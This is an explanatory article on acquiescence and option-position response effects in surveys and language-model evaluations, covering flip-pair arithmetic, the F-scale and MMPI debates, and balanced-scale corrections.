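# Acquiescence and option-position effects in questionnaires, in people and in language models

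## How the form of a question can change the answer

Response effects are changes in answers caused by the form of a question: its wording, the order of its options, or the letters and numbers beside them. Survey researchers have documented these effects in people since the 1920s. Computer scientists now look for them in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both groups rely on closed questions, which offer a fixed set of answers. These questions are easy to score, but each answer reflects both the respondent's opinion and their way of using the options.

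The wording of a question can change a poll's result even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose a pollster surveys 100 residents about making their city's buses free, and 40 want this, 40 do not, and 20 have no settled view. The pollster could ask them to agree or disagree with the statement "The city should make its buses free." If 16 of the 20 undecided residents agree, because agreeing is easy, the poll records 56% support. The pollster could instead ask, "Do you oppose free buses, yes or no?" If 14 of the undecided residents say yes, the poll records 46% support. A forced-choice question states both alternatives and asks which is closer to the resident's view, as in "Should the city make its buses free, or should passengers keep paying?" The undecided residents might split evenly on this question, which would put support at 50%.

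In a split-ballot experiment, random halves of a sample get different forms of the same question. HuffPost recounts one from Schuman and Presser's book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, run on the General Social Survey in 1974. In one half, 47% agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than women. The other half chose between stated alternatives, and 33% took that view. Those alternatives included "equally suited", which 63% chose, so the extra option may account for part of the drop.

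### Habits of answering

Acquiescence, or yes-saying, is the tendency to agree with a statement or answer "yes" whatever the content. It can be a passing reaction to one puzzling question, or a habit that a respondent carries from question to question, which psychologists call a response style. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviewed evidence that acquiescence is partly a response style. People's tendency to agree correlated at about 0.75 with the same tendency a month later, but only at about 0.35 after four years.

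Position preference is the tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list. People tend to favour options near the start when they read a list (primacy) and options near the end when they hear one (recency). Krosnick explains much of this by satisficing, or settling for the first acceptable answer to save effort. On that account, acquiescence has a similar source, since a tired respondent who looks first for reasons to agree may stop before finding any reason to disagree.

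Label preference is a tendency to choose an option because of its label, such as "A", "1" or "No". It is easy to confuse with position preference, because "A" usually comes first. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 language models read interviews with 189 people and rate eight symptoms of depression. In one format the letter A meant "not at all", and in another it meant "nearly every day". With the same interviews and symptom descriptions, swapping the letters changed the share of people flagged as depressed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. But if the letters were in alphabetical order both times, the swap also moved "nearly every day" from the bottom of the list to the top, so the shift could be due to position as much as to the letter.

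Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* lists typical cases: people understate their drinking and drug use, and overstate their churchgoing and their likelihood of voting. Unlike acquiescence, this bias depends on the content of the question. Someone who wants to pass for a voter will say yes to "Did you vote?" and no to "Did you stay at home on election day?", while an acquiescent respondent will say yes to both.

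Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the view its user has expressed. A model that answers "yes" to a question from a user who has revealed no opinion may be showing a preference for the word "yes" or for the first option, but it is not being sycophantic.

Test designers have long used balanced scales to guard against acquiescence. Half the items on a balanced scale are keyed so that agreeing counts for the thing measured, and half so that agreeing counts against it. A person who agrees with all ten items on such a scale scores five out of ten. They would score ten if agreeing counted for the thing measured on every item. Balancing keeps acquiescence from being mistaken for a strong opinion, but it does not reveal what the person thinks.

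### The arithmetic of a flip pair

For a single question, researchers can do something similar with a flip pair: two forms of the question that differ in a single response factor, for example "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let p+ be the share of answers supporting a policy when "yes" means support, and p- the share supporting it when "no" means support. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, combines them in two ways:

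stance = p+ + p- − 1

response pull = p+ − p-

Stance is the part of the answers that follows the content. Response pull is the part that follows the word, label or position.

Suppose 70% say yes to "Do you approve of the policy?" and 50% say yes to "Do you oppose the policy?" The first form gives p+ = 0.70. In the second form, "no" expresses support, and 50% said no, so p- = 0.50. The stance is 0.70 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.20, a lean towards the policy. The pull is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, towards "yes". Both quantities range from −1 to +1, and they are equal here only because p- happens to be 0.50.

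To see why this works, suppose a share q of respondents truly support the policy, and yes-saying adds an amount d to the "yes" answers in each form. Then p+ is q + d. In the second form the extra yeses count against the policy, so p- is q − d. Adding the two cancels d and leaves a stance of 2q − 1, which is the lead of supporters over opponents. Subtracting p- from p+ cancels q and leaves a pull of 2d. In the example, the public is divided 60 to 40 (q = 0.60), and yes-saying adds ten points to the "yes" answers in each form (d = 0.10).

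Both shares have to measure support. Comparing the two "yes" percentages, 70 and 50, would mix people's stance into the measure of bias, as Huang points out. If 70% approved, 30% opposed, and everyone answered consistently, the "yes" percentages would differ by 40 points without any bias.

Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, applied the same reasoning to people. They wrote reversed versions of 53 survey questions and gave them to respondents in the United States and China. On all but one question, recorded belief was higher when agreeing meant believing. One statement held that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election. Recorded belief was 64% with the original wording and 22% with the reversed wording, which gives a pull of 0.42 and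 a stance of −0.14. (Their "bias" is the d above, half the response pull.)

The negative stance does not show that most respondents disbelieved, because Hill and Roberts counted in both forms of the question "not sure" as not believing. If, for example, a fifth of respondents were unsure each time and a researcher counted half of them on each side, the shares would become 0.74 and 0.32. The stance would become positive, at 0.06, and the pull would stay at 0.42. The treatment of "don't know" answers can therefore change the stance considerably without changing the pull, provided that equal numbers are unsure in both forms.

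A pull of 0.42 is unusually large. Krosnick reports that, on average across ten studies, 52% of respondents agreed with an assertion and 42% disagreed with its opposite, a pull of 0.10. The pull also depends on who fills in the questionnaire. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated part of Hill and Roberts's experiment and found a pull of about 0.12 on the online platform used in the original, but about 0.05 on a panel with more careful respondents.

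### What the sum assumes

The formula assumes that the two wordings are true opposites, so that everyone who does not approve opposes, but many people do neither. Suppose that 50% approve of a policy, 30% oppose it and 20% are indifferent, and that all of them answer sincerely. The indifferent people say no to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", so p+ is 0.50 and p- is 0.70. The formula then gives a pull of 0.20 towards "no", even though nobody in this population habitually favours either answer.

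Some reversed statements are more exact opposites than others. "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump" cannot both be false. "Presidential candidates should accept the outcome" of a narrow loss and "need not accept" it are a less exact pair. Hill and Roberts checked whether loose opposites had produced their result by separating out 35 questions with unambiguous negations. The average bias was 8.9 points on those and 7.3 on the rest, but if loose opposites were the cause, it should have been larger on the rest. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, judged questions that begin "Don't you agree…?" unsuitable for measuring acquiescence, since a "yes" may signal either agreement or disagreement.

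The sum also assumes that the habit is equally strong in both forms. Hill and Roberts call this assumption untested and advise researchers to publish the results for each wording alongside the corrected figure.

Even when both assumptions hold, a flip pair doesn't show which respondents are yes-saying. The 70% and 50% in the worked example could come from a public in which everyone leans slightly towards "yes", or equally from one in which a fifth of people say yes to anything and 62.5% of the others support the policy, since 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.70 and 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. In the second case, the survey gives no information about what that fifth believes.

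One flip pair also can't show which feature of an answer the respondent prefers. When a question ends "yes or no?", a respondent who picks "yes" may be favoring the word itself, the first option or the affirmative verdict. Huang separates these by varying the question further, and uses the term "verdict attachment" for a preference for giving the affirmative verdict that remains when word, label and position are balanced.

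### How a language model answers a closed question

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a unit of text such as "Yes". At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the logarithm of that probability is the token's log probability. Base models are trained only to continue text. Instruction-tuned models, which include nearly all public chatbots, are also trained to follow requests. Researchers get a closed answer from either kind of model in one of two ways.

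The first method is to sample text. The program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the researcher repeats the question many times and counts the replies. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws unlikely tokens. A person or another model then has to sort any free-text replies, because some will be hedged answers or refusals.

The second method is to compare the log probabilities of the permitted answers without sampling. Lin did this by starting the model's reply with the cue "Answer:" and recording how probable each option was as the next piece of text. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.45, "No" has 0.30, and all other continuations together have 0.25. The natural logarithms of the first two are about −0.80 and −1.20, and the difference of 0.4 means that "Yes" is about 1.5 times as likely as "No". Rescaled to sum to one, the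 probabilities of the two permitted answers are 0.60 and 0.40. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), such probabilities can approximate how often each answer would appear if someone sent the same question many times.

Using token probabilities raises practical problems. Some companies reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none. The first token may begin a preamble such as "My answer is", or a refusal. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes discarding every token that was not a form of "yes" or "no", after which most models' probabilities lay close to 0 or 1. Even a model that is certain of each answer can have no stance across a flip pair. If it is certain to say "yes" to both forms, then p+ = 1 and p- = 0, so its stance is zero and its pull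 is 1. In reasoning models, which write out a train of thought before replying, the answer's probabilities also depend on that reasoning.

The method used to read a model's answers can affect how much label and position preference a researcher finds. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten models predict how particular Americans and Germans had answered political surveys, and read the predictions in eight ways. They then reversed the order of the options and replaced their full text with letters or other labels. They measured agreement across these versions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the largest models, agreement was only 0.27 when answers were read from first-token probabilities, but 0.74 when the models had to write one of the valid options into a fixed template. First-token probabilities may therefore show more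 label and position preference than the model's written answers do. Because the models were predicting other people's answers, the figures measure the stability of those predictions, not of the models' own opinions.

### Asking again without being remembered

People remember what a pollster has just asked, and this can change their next answer. In December 2008, Pew Research Center found that 88% of respondents were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when the question came right after one about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% when it didn't. A person who has just said yes to "Do you approve?" will notice "Do you oppose?" and may choose an answer that seems consistent. Survey researchers therefore usually give the two forms to different people, so their p+ and p- describe groups.

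A language model has no such memory unless someone supplies it. It works only from the text in each request, so it can't use an earlier exchange that the request leaves out. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its standard interface for developers as stateless for this reason, though an optional feature now stores conversations for a few minutes. A researcher can therefore put both halves of a flip pair to the same model thousands of times, in every order and with every label, without any answer influencing the next. Huang made 1,353,104 such requests to ten models about twenty moral dilemmas.

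Repeating a question to a model gives a more precise estimate for that one respondent. For people, p+ = 0.70 means that seven in ten of them gave the supporting answer. For a model, it means that one system gave that answer in seven of ten attempts, and asking it a million more times adds no new respondents or questions. Huang therefore bases the margins of error on the dilemmas, at most eighteen in any comparison, rather than on the million-odd calls.

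## The authoritarianism scale: agreement with the content, or just agreement?

In 1950 Theodor Adorno, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and Nevitt Sanford published *The Authoritarian Personality*, a study of why fascism appeals to some people. Its best-known questionnaire was the F scale (F for fascism). According to Martin (2001), the project's most important aim was to show that people who scored high on it were also ethnocentric, meaning hostile to groups other than their own.

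A typical F-scale statement reads "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn." Agreeing counted as authoritarian on every item, so a person who agreed with everything got the highest possible score. *The Use of Covariance Structure Analysis for the Exploration of Acquiescence* (Jordan, 1977) explains that Adorno and colleagues had originally included some items on which disagreeing counted as authoritarian, but dropped them because they correlated poorly with the total score. Yes-saying may have caused those poor correlations. If agreeing raises the score on most items, a habit of agreeing strengthens the correlations among those items and weakens the reversed items' correlations with the total. A researcher who keeps only the most consistent items will then discard the ones that would have revealed the habit.

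### Response sets before the F scale

Educational psychologists had already noticed this habit in school tests. In 1927 Fritz examined the wrong answers to a very difficult test with equal numbers of true and false statements. Random guessing would have split the errors evenly, but people had marked "true" in well over half of them. In 1938 Lentz proposed the name "acquiescence" for the general preference for answers such as "true", "yes", "like" and "agree".

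In 1946, the American psychologist Lee Cronbach classed acquiescence as a kind of response set. He defined a response set as a habit or temporary disposition that makes a person answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. In *Response Sets*, Messick also lists guessing when unsure, working fast rather than carefully, and choosing the middle or the extremes of a rating scale.

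In Cronbach's test for a response set, the researcher subtracts each person's number of "false" answers from their number of "true" ones, then checks whether this difference is reliable, for example by seeing if one half of the test predicts the other. Without that check, Fritz's result could mean only that everybody leans slightly towards "true", which would raise or lower everyone's score together without changing their ranking.

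Cronbach also saw that students show acquiescence only when they are unsure of an answer. Weak students who guess "true" get the true statements right by luck, so those items separate strong students from weak ones less well than the false statements do. In 1950 Cronbach recommended clear instructions and multiple-choice questions. Multiple choice became the most popular format for ability tests, but it suits personality questionnaires poorly, and most of these continued to use statements that people agree or disagree with.

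### Reversing the statements

Psychologists wrote reversed versions of the F scale statements and gave both versions to the same people to find out how much of an F score was mere agreement. Anyone answering by content should agree with a statement and disagree with its reversal. If disagreeing with a reversed statement is scored as authoritarian, scores on the two scales should then have a strong positive correlation.

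Scores on F-scale statements and on their reversals correlated only weakly. Bass (1955) gave 84 people 28 statements and their reversals and found a correlation of about 0.20. Christie, Havel and Seidenberg (1958) used ten statements and found correlations of about 0.05 in a sample of 152 and 0.19 in a sample of 346. They also had trouble finding students who scored high on the original scale and firmly rejected the reversals. The people who agreed most strongly with the original statements answered the reversals almost at random.

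Bass concluded that about three-quarters of the reliable variance in F scores came from acquiescence and only a quarter from authoritarianism, as Bergquist recounts in *The Authoritarian Personality I*. (Variance measures how much people's scores differ, and the reliable part is what remains after random error.) Chapman and Bock reached a much lower figure in 1958, by treating each person's two scores as sums:

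original score = content + agreement + error

reversed score = content − agreement + error

This applies the logic of the flip pair to differences between people. Multiplying the two lines and averaging over everyone shows that the covariance of the two scores equals the variance of content minus the variance of agreement. A correlation near zero therefore means that content and agreement contribute about equally to the differences between people, not that content has no influence.

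Jordan repeated the analysis for six samples, including three that Chapman and Campbell had collected. The table gives the correlation between the original and reversed scales, followed by the sources of variance in the original scale.

| Sample | People | Correlation | Content | Agreement | Shared | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bass | 84 | 0.20 | 30% | 19% | 34% | 17% |
| Chapman and Campbell, first | 134 | 0.17 | 30% | 17% | 20% | 33% |
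| Chapman and Campbell, second | 144 | −0.01 | 21% | 21% | 12% | 46% |
| Chapman and Campbell, unpublished | 184 | 0.29 | 32% | 13% | 27% | 28% |
| Christie and colleagues, smaller | 152 | 0.05 | 25% | 20% | 7% | 48% |
| Christie and colleagues, larger | 346 | 0.19 | 31% | 14% | 14% | 41% |

The "shared" column arises because people with more authoritarian views also tended to agree more with statements in general. The two tendencies add up on the original scale, which widens the spread of scores, and cancel on the reversed scale, which narrows it. The shared part is large in Bass's sample, but even if we counted all of it as agreement, agreement would account for 53 of the 83 points of reliable variance, or 64%, which is less than three-quarters.

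So the F scale did measure authoritarian attitudes, but its scores also reflected a great deal of yes-saying. Jordan describes its acquiescence components as among the largest for any published scale. This matters most when researchers correlate F scores with another questionnaire on which agreeing also raises the score. Habitual yes-saying then raises both scores, so their correlation will be too high. *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes* raised this possibility about the F scale's reported links with ethnocentrism, rigidity, dogmatism and xenophobia, including the one Adorno and colleagues most wanted to demonstrate.

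### What counts as the opposite of a statement

All these estimates, like the sum for a flip pair, assume that the reversals are true opposites. Barchard and Russell (2020), in *Why Factor Analyses with Negatively Keyed Items Fail*, give the example of a favourable statement about cats. One person disagrees because they dislike cats, another because they are allergic, and a third because they feel neutral. Their disagreement therefore need not predict whether they would agree with an unfavourable statement.

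People can also sincerely agree with two statements meant as opposites. A parent may agree that children should learn obedience and also that they should learn to question authority, with different occasions in mind. The psychologist Milton Rokeach objected in 1967 that agreeing with both versions is not necessarily a sign of acquiescence. Ray (2005), in *Acquiescent Response Tendency*, grants the point but thinks it still reflects badly on the scale's author. If people do not see the two statements as opposites, the author has misunderstood the attitude being measured. That is fair, but the problem is then badly chosen opposites rather than acquiescence. The questionnaire needs new items, and subtracting each person's tendency to agree would not fix it.

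The tone of a reversal can matter as much as its meaning. F-scale statements are sweeping, and Christie and colleagues made their reversals more cautious. Jackson, Messick and Solley (1957) kept the sweeping tone and, unlike Christie and colleagues, found that people who agreed with the originals tended to agree with the reversals too. With both scales scored for authoritarianism, Jordan's figures give a correlation of about −0.35. Agreement accounted for 43% of the variance in the original scale and content for 19%.

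A taste for bold generalisations could produce both results. Someone with this taste would accept both of Jackson's versions and so look like a yes-sayer. The same person would accept Christie's bold original and reject the cautious reversal, and so look like a consistent authoritarian. Jordan looked for a separate taste of this kind in data Morf collected in 1968, using both sweeping and cautious statements keyed in both directions, and found that it accounted for almost none of the variance. The test was imperfect because the statements were not properly matched, and Jordan's later data suggested that sweeping wording may instead strengthen ordinary acquiescence.

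Campbell, Siegman and Rees (1967), in *Direction-of-wording effects in the relationships between scales*, avoided the dispute over reversed items by examining correlations between different scales. If yes-saying affects the answers, scales on which agreement raises the score should correlate too strongly with one another and too weakly with scales on which disagreement raises it. Campbell and colleagues found this effect in every study they examined. It was strong for the F scale, even if one rejects every attempt to reverse the items. However, the direction of wording rarely mattered more than the traits the scales shared.

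### Yes-saying as a personality trait

While some psychologists were trying to remove acquiescence, others studied the people who showed it. Couch and Keniston (1960) counted how often each person agreed with 360 statements on varied subjects, so that no single opinion could explain a high total. They called the people who agreed most "yeasayers" and those who agreed least "naysayers". Yeasayers were more extroverted, expressive and impulsive. On this view, a habit of agreeing is part of someone's temperament, and a test might measure it deliberately.

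The claim became more contentious when psychologists applied it to the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-false questionnaire that clinicians used to help diagnose mental illness. In *Acquiescence and the Factorial Interpretation of the MMPI*, Jackson and Messick (1960) noticed that the scales that stood out on its largest factor, a source of variation that many items or scales appear to share, were those with the most items keyed "true". In later samples of prisoners, hospital patients and students, they attributed between 25% and 45% of the variance that the scales shared to acquiescence, and most of the rest to giving socially desirable answers. If they were right, MMPI scores depended much more on how patients answered questions than on what was wrong with them.

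### Rorer's "Great Response-Style Myth"

Leonard Rorer attacked this line of research in his 1965 paper *The Great Response-Style Myth*. He began by separating two ideas that others had confused. A "set" was a wish to present oneself in a certain way, while a "style" was a tendency to pick one answer category too often, regardless of the item. Acquiescence, in the sense used here, is a style, not a set.

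Rorer accepted that people favour certain answers when they have to guess, as on Fritz's test. But he argued that people describing their own sleep or appetite generally know the answer, so evidence from hard examinations doesn't apply to them.

Rorer also argued that if yes-saying were a trait, people who agree too much on one questionnaire should do so on the next. He pointed out that different measures of acquiescence hardly correlated with each other. Some people had accepted both an F-scale statement and its reversal, but he thought that faulty reversals could explain this.

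That left the MMPI, where items keyed "true" did behave differently from items keyed "false". Rorer argued that the two groups of items also differed in content. On the hysteria scale, for example, many "true" items are physical complaints, such as a lump in the throat, while many "false" items are about shyness, anger or distrust of others, which people deny by answering "false". Patients may have the complaints without denying these feelings, so a difference between the two halves could come entirely from content.

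Rorer separated keying from content by rewording the items so that the same content called for the opposite answer. People answered both versions, two weeks apart. Among 96 men, the "true" and "false" halves of the hysteria scale correlated at only 0.01, but each half correlated with its reworded version, at 0.66 and 0.54. The men had followed the content when the required answer changed, which a habit of saying "true" cannot explain.

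Rorer estimated that acquiescence produced 4% and 5% of the variance in two scales that mark the MMPI's main factors, while content produced 85% and 69%. Jackson and Messick's method had implied 64% for acquiescence in the second scale. They had relied on whichever items happened to be keyed true or false, whereas Rorer compared two wordings of the same item. His method clearly better separates a habit of answering from a difference in subject matter.

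### The replies

Jackson and Messick answered that Rorer's design had led him to underestimate acquiescence. Rorer estimated it by measuring how much better people's answers matched when they took the identical test twice than when the second test was reworded. But the people who took the identical test waited four weeks between tests, and the others only two. The longer wait would make the identical-test group's answers match less well and so shrink the estimate. Jordan agrees that this probably happened, but doubts that correcting for it could raise the estimate from 5% to the major part of the variance.

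Their second reply distinguished two ways of reversing an item. "I am happy" can become "I am not happy", which is a negation, or "I am sad", which is an opposite. A person ready to accept almost any characteristic as a description of themselves would say "true" to both "I am happy" and "I am sad", but "false" to "I am not happy". Since most of the reversed MMPI items were negations, such a person would look consistent. *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (1966) therefore distinguishes a tendency to agree with items from a tendency to accept characteristics.

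Rorer's data could not rule this out, so Jordan tested it directly with 199 students in New York, who answered items in all four combinations of wording and keying. The students showed a strong tendency simply to agree. The objection was logically sound, but the tendency to accept characteristics was small and had no connection with impulsiveness or quick responding, even though the theory had predicted both connections.

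In 1969, Bock, Dicken and Van Pelt found, much as Rorer had, that acquiescence accounted for little of the variance on two MMPI scales, 2% on one and 5% on the other. On the first scale, however, the tendency to agree correlated at 0.47 with the trait itself. This overlap added another 11% of the variance, more than five times the contribution of acquiescence alone. Even a small tendency to agree can therefore distort a test noticeably if it correlates with the trait being measured.

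Peabody (1966), in *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, concluded that response bias was a major factor on the F scale but not on the MMPI. The F scale's items were ambiguous and were all keyed in the same direction. Peabody also thought that people tend to agree when they are uncertain, which fits both Fritz's examination and Rorer's objection to generalising from it. People usually know whether they have headaches (an MMPI topic), but may never have considered which virtues children most need (an F scale topic).

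### How much balanced scales settled

Balanced scales offered a way to separate acquiescence from agreement with the content, and they also weakened Rorer's argument that measures of acquiescence fail to correlate. A researcher can count the agreements on a balanced scale without reverse-scoring any item. If yes-saying did not exist, this count would be mostly noise, yet it has proved reliable on well-made balanced scales.

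A scale can be balanced without awkward negations. In *The Development and Validation of a Balanced Dogmatism Scale*, Ray (1970) wrote new statements expressing what an undogmatic person might believe. The 36-item scale had a reliability of 0.91 among students and 0.78 among adults in the community.

But a scale can have equal numbers of opposing items and still give one set more weight. In *Attitude Content and Agreement Set In the Autonomy Scale*, Hare and Peabody studied a scale of 36 items, half worded in favour of independence and half in favour of authority. In all nine of their student samples, from the United States, the Philippines and Africa, answers to the authoritarian items varied more. Those items therefore had more weight in the total, which still correlated with the number of "yes" answers, at about −0.30 on average. Even so, religion and father's occupation were related to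 the attitude in several samples and showed no consistent relation to yes-saying. Hare and Peabody concluded from this that the scale mostly measured content.

Bob Altemeyer's Right-Wing Authoritarianism scale of 1981, which includes items keyed in both directions, replaced the F scale. The old problem can return when researchers shorten a questionnaire to save time. The Authoritarians' *A Shorter Version of the RWA Scale* criticizes some shortened versions for not being balanced at all.

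### Separating the trait from the tendency to agree

Psychologists now usually treat acquiescence as one part of every answer:

answer − midpoint = keying × trait + agreement tendency + error

Keying is +1 if agreeing counts for the trait and −1 if it counts against it. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the midpoint is 3. Suppose someone gives a 4 both to "I am talkative" and to "I am quiet". Ignoring error, the two answers give:

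trait + agreement tendency = 1

−trait + agreement tendency = 1

Adding the equations gives an agreement tendency of +1, and subtracting them gives a trait score of 0. This person is neither talkative nor quiet, but answers one point too high on both items. Someone who gives a 5 and a 3 has the same agreement tendency but a trait score of +1. Two answers are too few for a firm conclusion, since a person may be talkative at home and quiet at work, so researchers average over many pairs.

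The simplest correction is to subtract each person's mean answer from all of their answers. Suppose the same questionnaire also asks whether people are tidy and whether they are careless, and someone answers 5 to "talkative", 3 to "quiet", 4 to "tidy" and 4 to "careless". Their mean is 4, so their corrected answers are +1, −1, 0 and 0, which describe a talkative person of average tidiness.

Centring needs a balanced set of items. If all the statements were about being talkative, a talkative person would have a high mean, and subtracting it would remove the trait along with the habit of agreeing. When the items are balanced, ordinary scoring already gives the right total for each trait. Reversing the 3 on "quiet" leaves it at 3, and the average of 5 and 3 is one point above the midpoint. But centring does change the individual answers and therefore the correlations between them, which psychologists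 use to decide which items belong together.

The random-intercept factor model makes the same correction statistically. Each item has its own average and its own loading, which is how strongly it is connected to the trait. The model also adds a single amount per person, the random intercept, to all of that person's answers before any reverse-scoring, and estimates how much this amount varies between people.

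Acquiescence makes items with the same keying look more similar than they are, and items with opposite keying look less opposed. Suppose a trait has a variance of 1, two items have loadings of 0.6 on it, and the tendency to agree has a variance of 0.10 and is uncorrelated with the trait. If the items have the same keying, their covariance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.10 = 0.46. If one is keyed in the opposite direction, it is −0.36 + 0.10 = −0.26. Without acquiescence, the covariances would be 0.36 and −0.36.

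The model has three limits. In its usual form, people's readiness to agree is uncorrelated with the trait, but the correlations in the F-scale samples were between 0.16 and 0.73. A person's readiness to agree also adds the same amount to every item, although ambiguous or sweeping statements may attract more agreement. And because each item has its own average, the model detects only differences between people. If everyone rated their agreement one point too high, the model would include the excess in the item averages.

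Carelessness can also look like acquiescence. Respondents who overlook the word "not" will give the same answer to both versions of an item, and even a few of them can make the reversed items appear to measure a separate trait.

### What correction does to personality data

Most of the recent evidence comes from questionnaires about the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Acquiescence typically causes only about 3–5% of the variance in personality and attitude scales, but the share varies between groups. Soto, John, Gosling and Potter (2008) analysed online answers from about 230,000 people aged 10 to 20. Younger respondents differed more from each other in how readily they agreed, which distorted the correlations that normally reveal the five traits. Even after allowing for acquiescence, the items for most traits became more consistent with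 each other as age increased, or easier to tell apart from the items for other traits.

Rammstedt and Farmer (2013) found a similar distortion among less educated adults, whose answers fitted the five-trait pattern better after correction for acquiescence. Danner, Aichholzer and Rammstedt (2015) also found that acquiescence could distort the pattern. On a scale keyed in only one direction, acquiescence instead makes the items look more consistent than they are, as it did on the F scale.

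Jordan had found the same difference between groups of students decades earlier. Students from a technical college had much lower vocabulary scores than those from academic colleges, and their agreement component was about twice as large, although the components for content and error were similar. Researchers comparing two such groups on the original F scale could therefore mistake a difference in yes-saying for a difference in politics. The correction matters most in the groups where agreement is strongest, and researchers who develop a test on university students may see little sign of the problem.

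In the studies that Krosnick reviewed, the tendency to agree was fairly stable over a month but much less so over four years. Evidence that it carries across topics is also mixed. Couch and Keniston's agreement score correlated at 0.50 with one of the MMPI's main scales and at −0.34 with another that consists entirely of "false" items, which suggests that some of the tendency carried over to a different test. But the first of those scales mainly measures anxiety and self-doubt, so part of its correlation may reflect content. It is safer to estimate a person's tendency from balanced items in the same questionnaire than to use a figure from another test or another year.

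## Who is to blame for crime: agree-disagree statements against a choice of two

Psychologists can balance a personality questionnaire because it has many items, but an opinion poll often has room for only one question on a subject. If that question asks people to agree or disagree with a statement, yes-saying raises the published percentage who agree.

In the 1970s the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested the effect of question format by asking Americans about the causes of crime. Some people said whether they agreed that individuals were "more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness" in the United States. Others heard the same statement with "individuals" and "social conditions" swapped. A third version was a forced choice that, according to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), began "Which in your opinion is more to blame" and offered individuals or social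 conditions as the answers.

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports that 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, but only 43.2% disagreed with the statement that social conditions were more to blame. The flip-pair formulas give a stance of 0.03, meaning that opinion was almost evenly split, and a pull of 0.16. A pollster who used only the statement blaming individuals would have reported that about 60% held that view. A pollster who used only the other statement could have reported that 57% blamed social conditions, assuming that everyone who did not disagree agreed.

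Different people heard each statement, so nobody contradicted themselves. If the same people had heard both, those who consistently blamed individuals would count towards both percentages and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining gap is the share who agree with both statements minus the share who disagree with both. The share who disagree with both can't be negative, so at least 16% of people would have had to agree with both.

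Agreeing with both statements is inconsistent, since individuals and social conditions cannot each be more to blame than the other, but someone who blames them equally can reasonably disagree with both. If 10% of people blamed them equally and answered sincerely, at least 26% would have had to agree with both statements to produce the same gap. The experiment may therefore understate yes-saying.

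Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that the effect of the wording varied with education, so researchers using different forms would draw different conclusions about how educational groups compare. Suppose that half of graduates and half of early school-leavers blame individuals, and that yes-saying adds ten points to agreement among the school-leavers only. If the statement blames individuals, 60% of school-leavers and 50% of graduates will appear to hold that view. If it blames social conditions, 60% of school-leavers will agree, so only 40% will appear to blame individuals, compared with 50% of graduates. The first poll would suggest that education makes people less inclined to blame individuals, and the second that it makes them more inclined to do so.

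Survey analysts often compare groups rather than trust raw percentages, assuming that any effect of the wording is the same in each group and cancels out. This is often reasonable, but it can fail with agree-disagree statements. *The Pragmatic American* raises a similar doubt about research on attitudes to crime. Several studies had found that people who blamed offenders' characters were not much less likely to blame their circumstances, which criminologists took as a sign of pragmatism. But if a tendency to agree raises scores on both kinds of blame, it could hide a real opposition between the two views.

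### How large is the effect?

In *Survey Research*, Krosnick puts the average effect of acquiescence at about 10%. This estimate is based partly on the ten-study comparison of opposite statements, where the average pull was 0.10. Krosnick also averaged seven studies and found that 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. The difference is 12 points, compared with 16 for the same measure in the crime experiment. Subtracting the people who disagreed with both removes random answering, since someone who picks answers at random is as likely to disagree twice as to agree twice.

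In another eight studies, the share of people who agreed with an assertion was on average 14 percentage points higher than the share who chose the same view in a forced-choice question. This implies a much larger effect than the other figures do, although the numbers look similar. If the forced choice is neutral, the comparison captures only what acquiescence adds to one wording, which is half the gap between opposite wordings. A 10-point gap between opposite wordings should therefore produce a difference of about 5 points in this comparison, rather than the 14 observed.

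Differences in the questions may account for some of the discrepancy between the studies, and differences in the stated alternatives may account for more. Kalton and Schuman note that naming a real alternative often changes answers considerably, sometimes because it brings in a new issue. Adding "or oppose" to "Do you favour this?" usually makes little difference. The crime question is unusually good for comparing the two formats, because the agree-disagree statements already name both possible culprits, so the forced choice adds no new idea.

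Krosnick's 10% is therefore best read as the gap between the results of two opposite wordings, not as the share of people who agree with everything. A single agree-disagree question would overstate agreement by about five points on average.

Some evidence of acquiescence does not depend on finding statements that are exact opposites. When an experimenter asks no question but has people guess which answer the experimenter has in mind, they guess "agree" much more often than "disagree". People also answer true-false questions correctly more often when the right answer is "true".

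### Why people agree

Many psychologists attribute yes-saying to personality, arguing that agreeable people go along with a questionnaire much as they go along with other people. Sociologists have put more weight on deference. Respondents who see the researcher as having higher status may assume the researcher believes the statement and agree with it out of respect.

Krosnick attributes acquiescence to satisficing, in which people look first for reasons to agree and stop there if they are tired or find the question difficult. Satisficers who make even less effort may agree without considering the statement, because agreeing is easy and polite.

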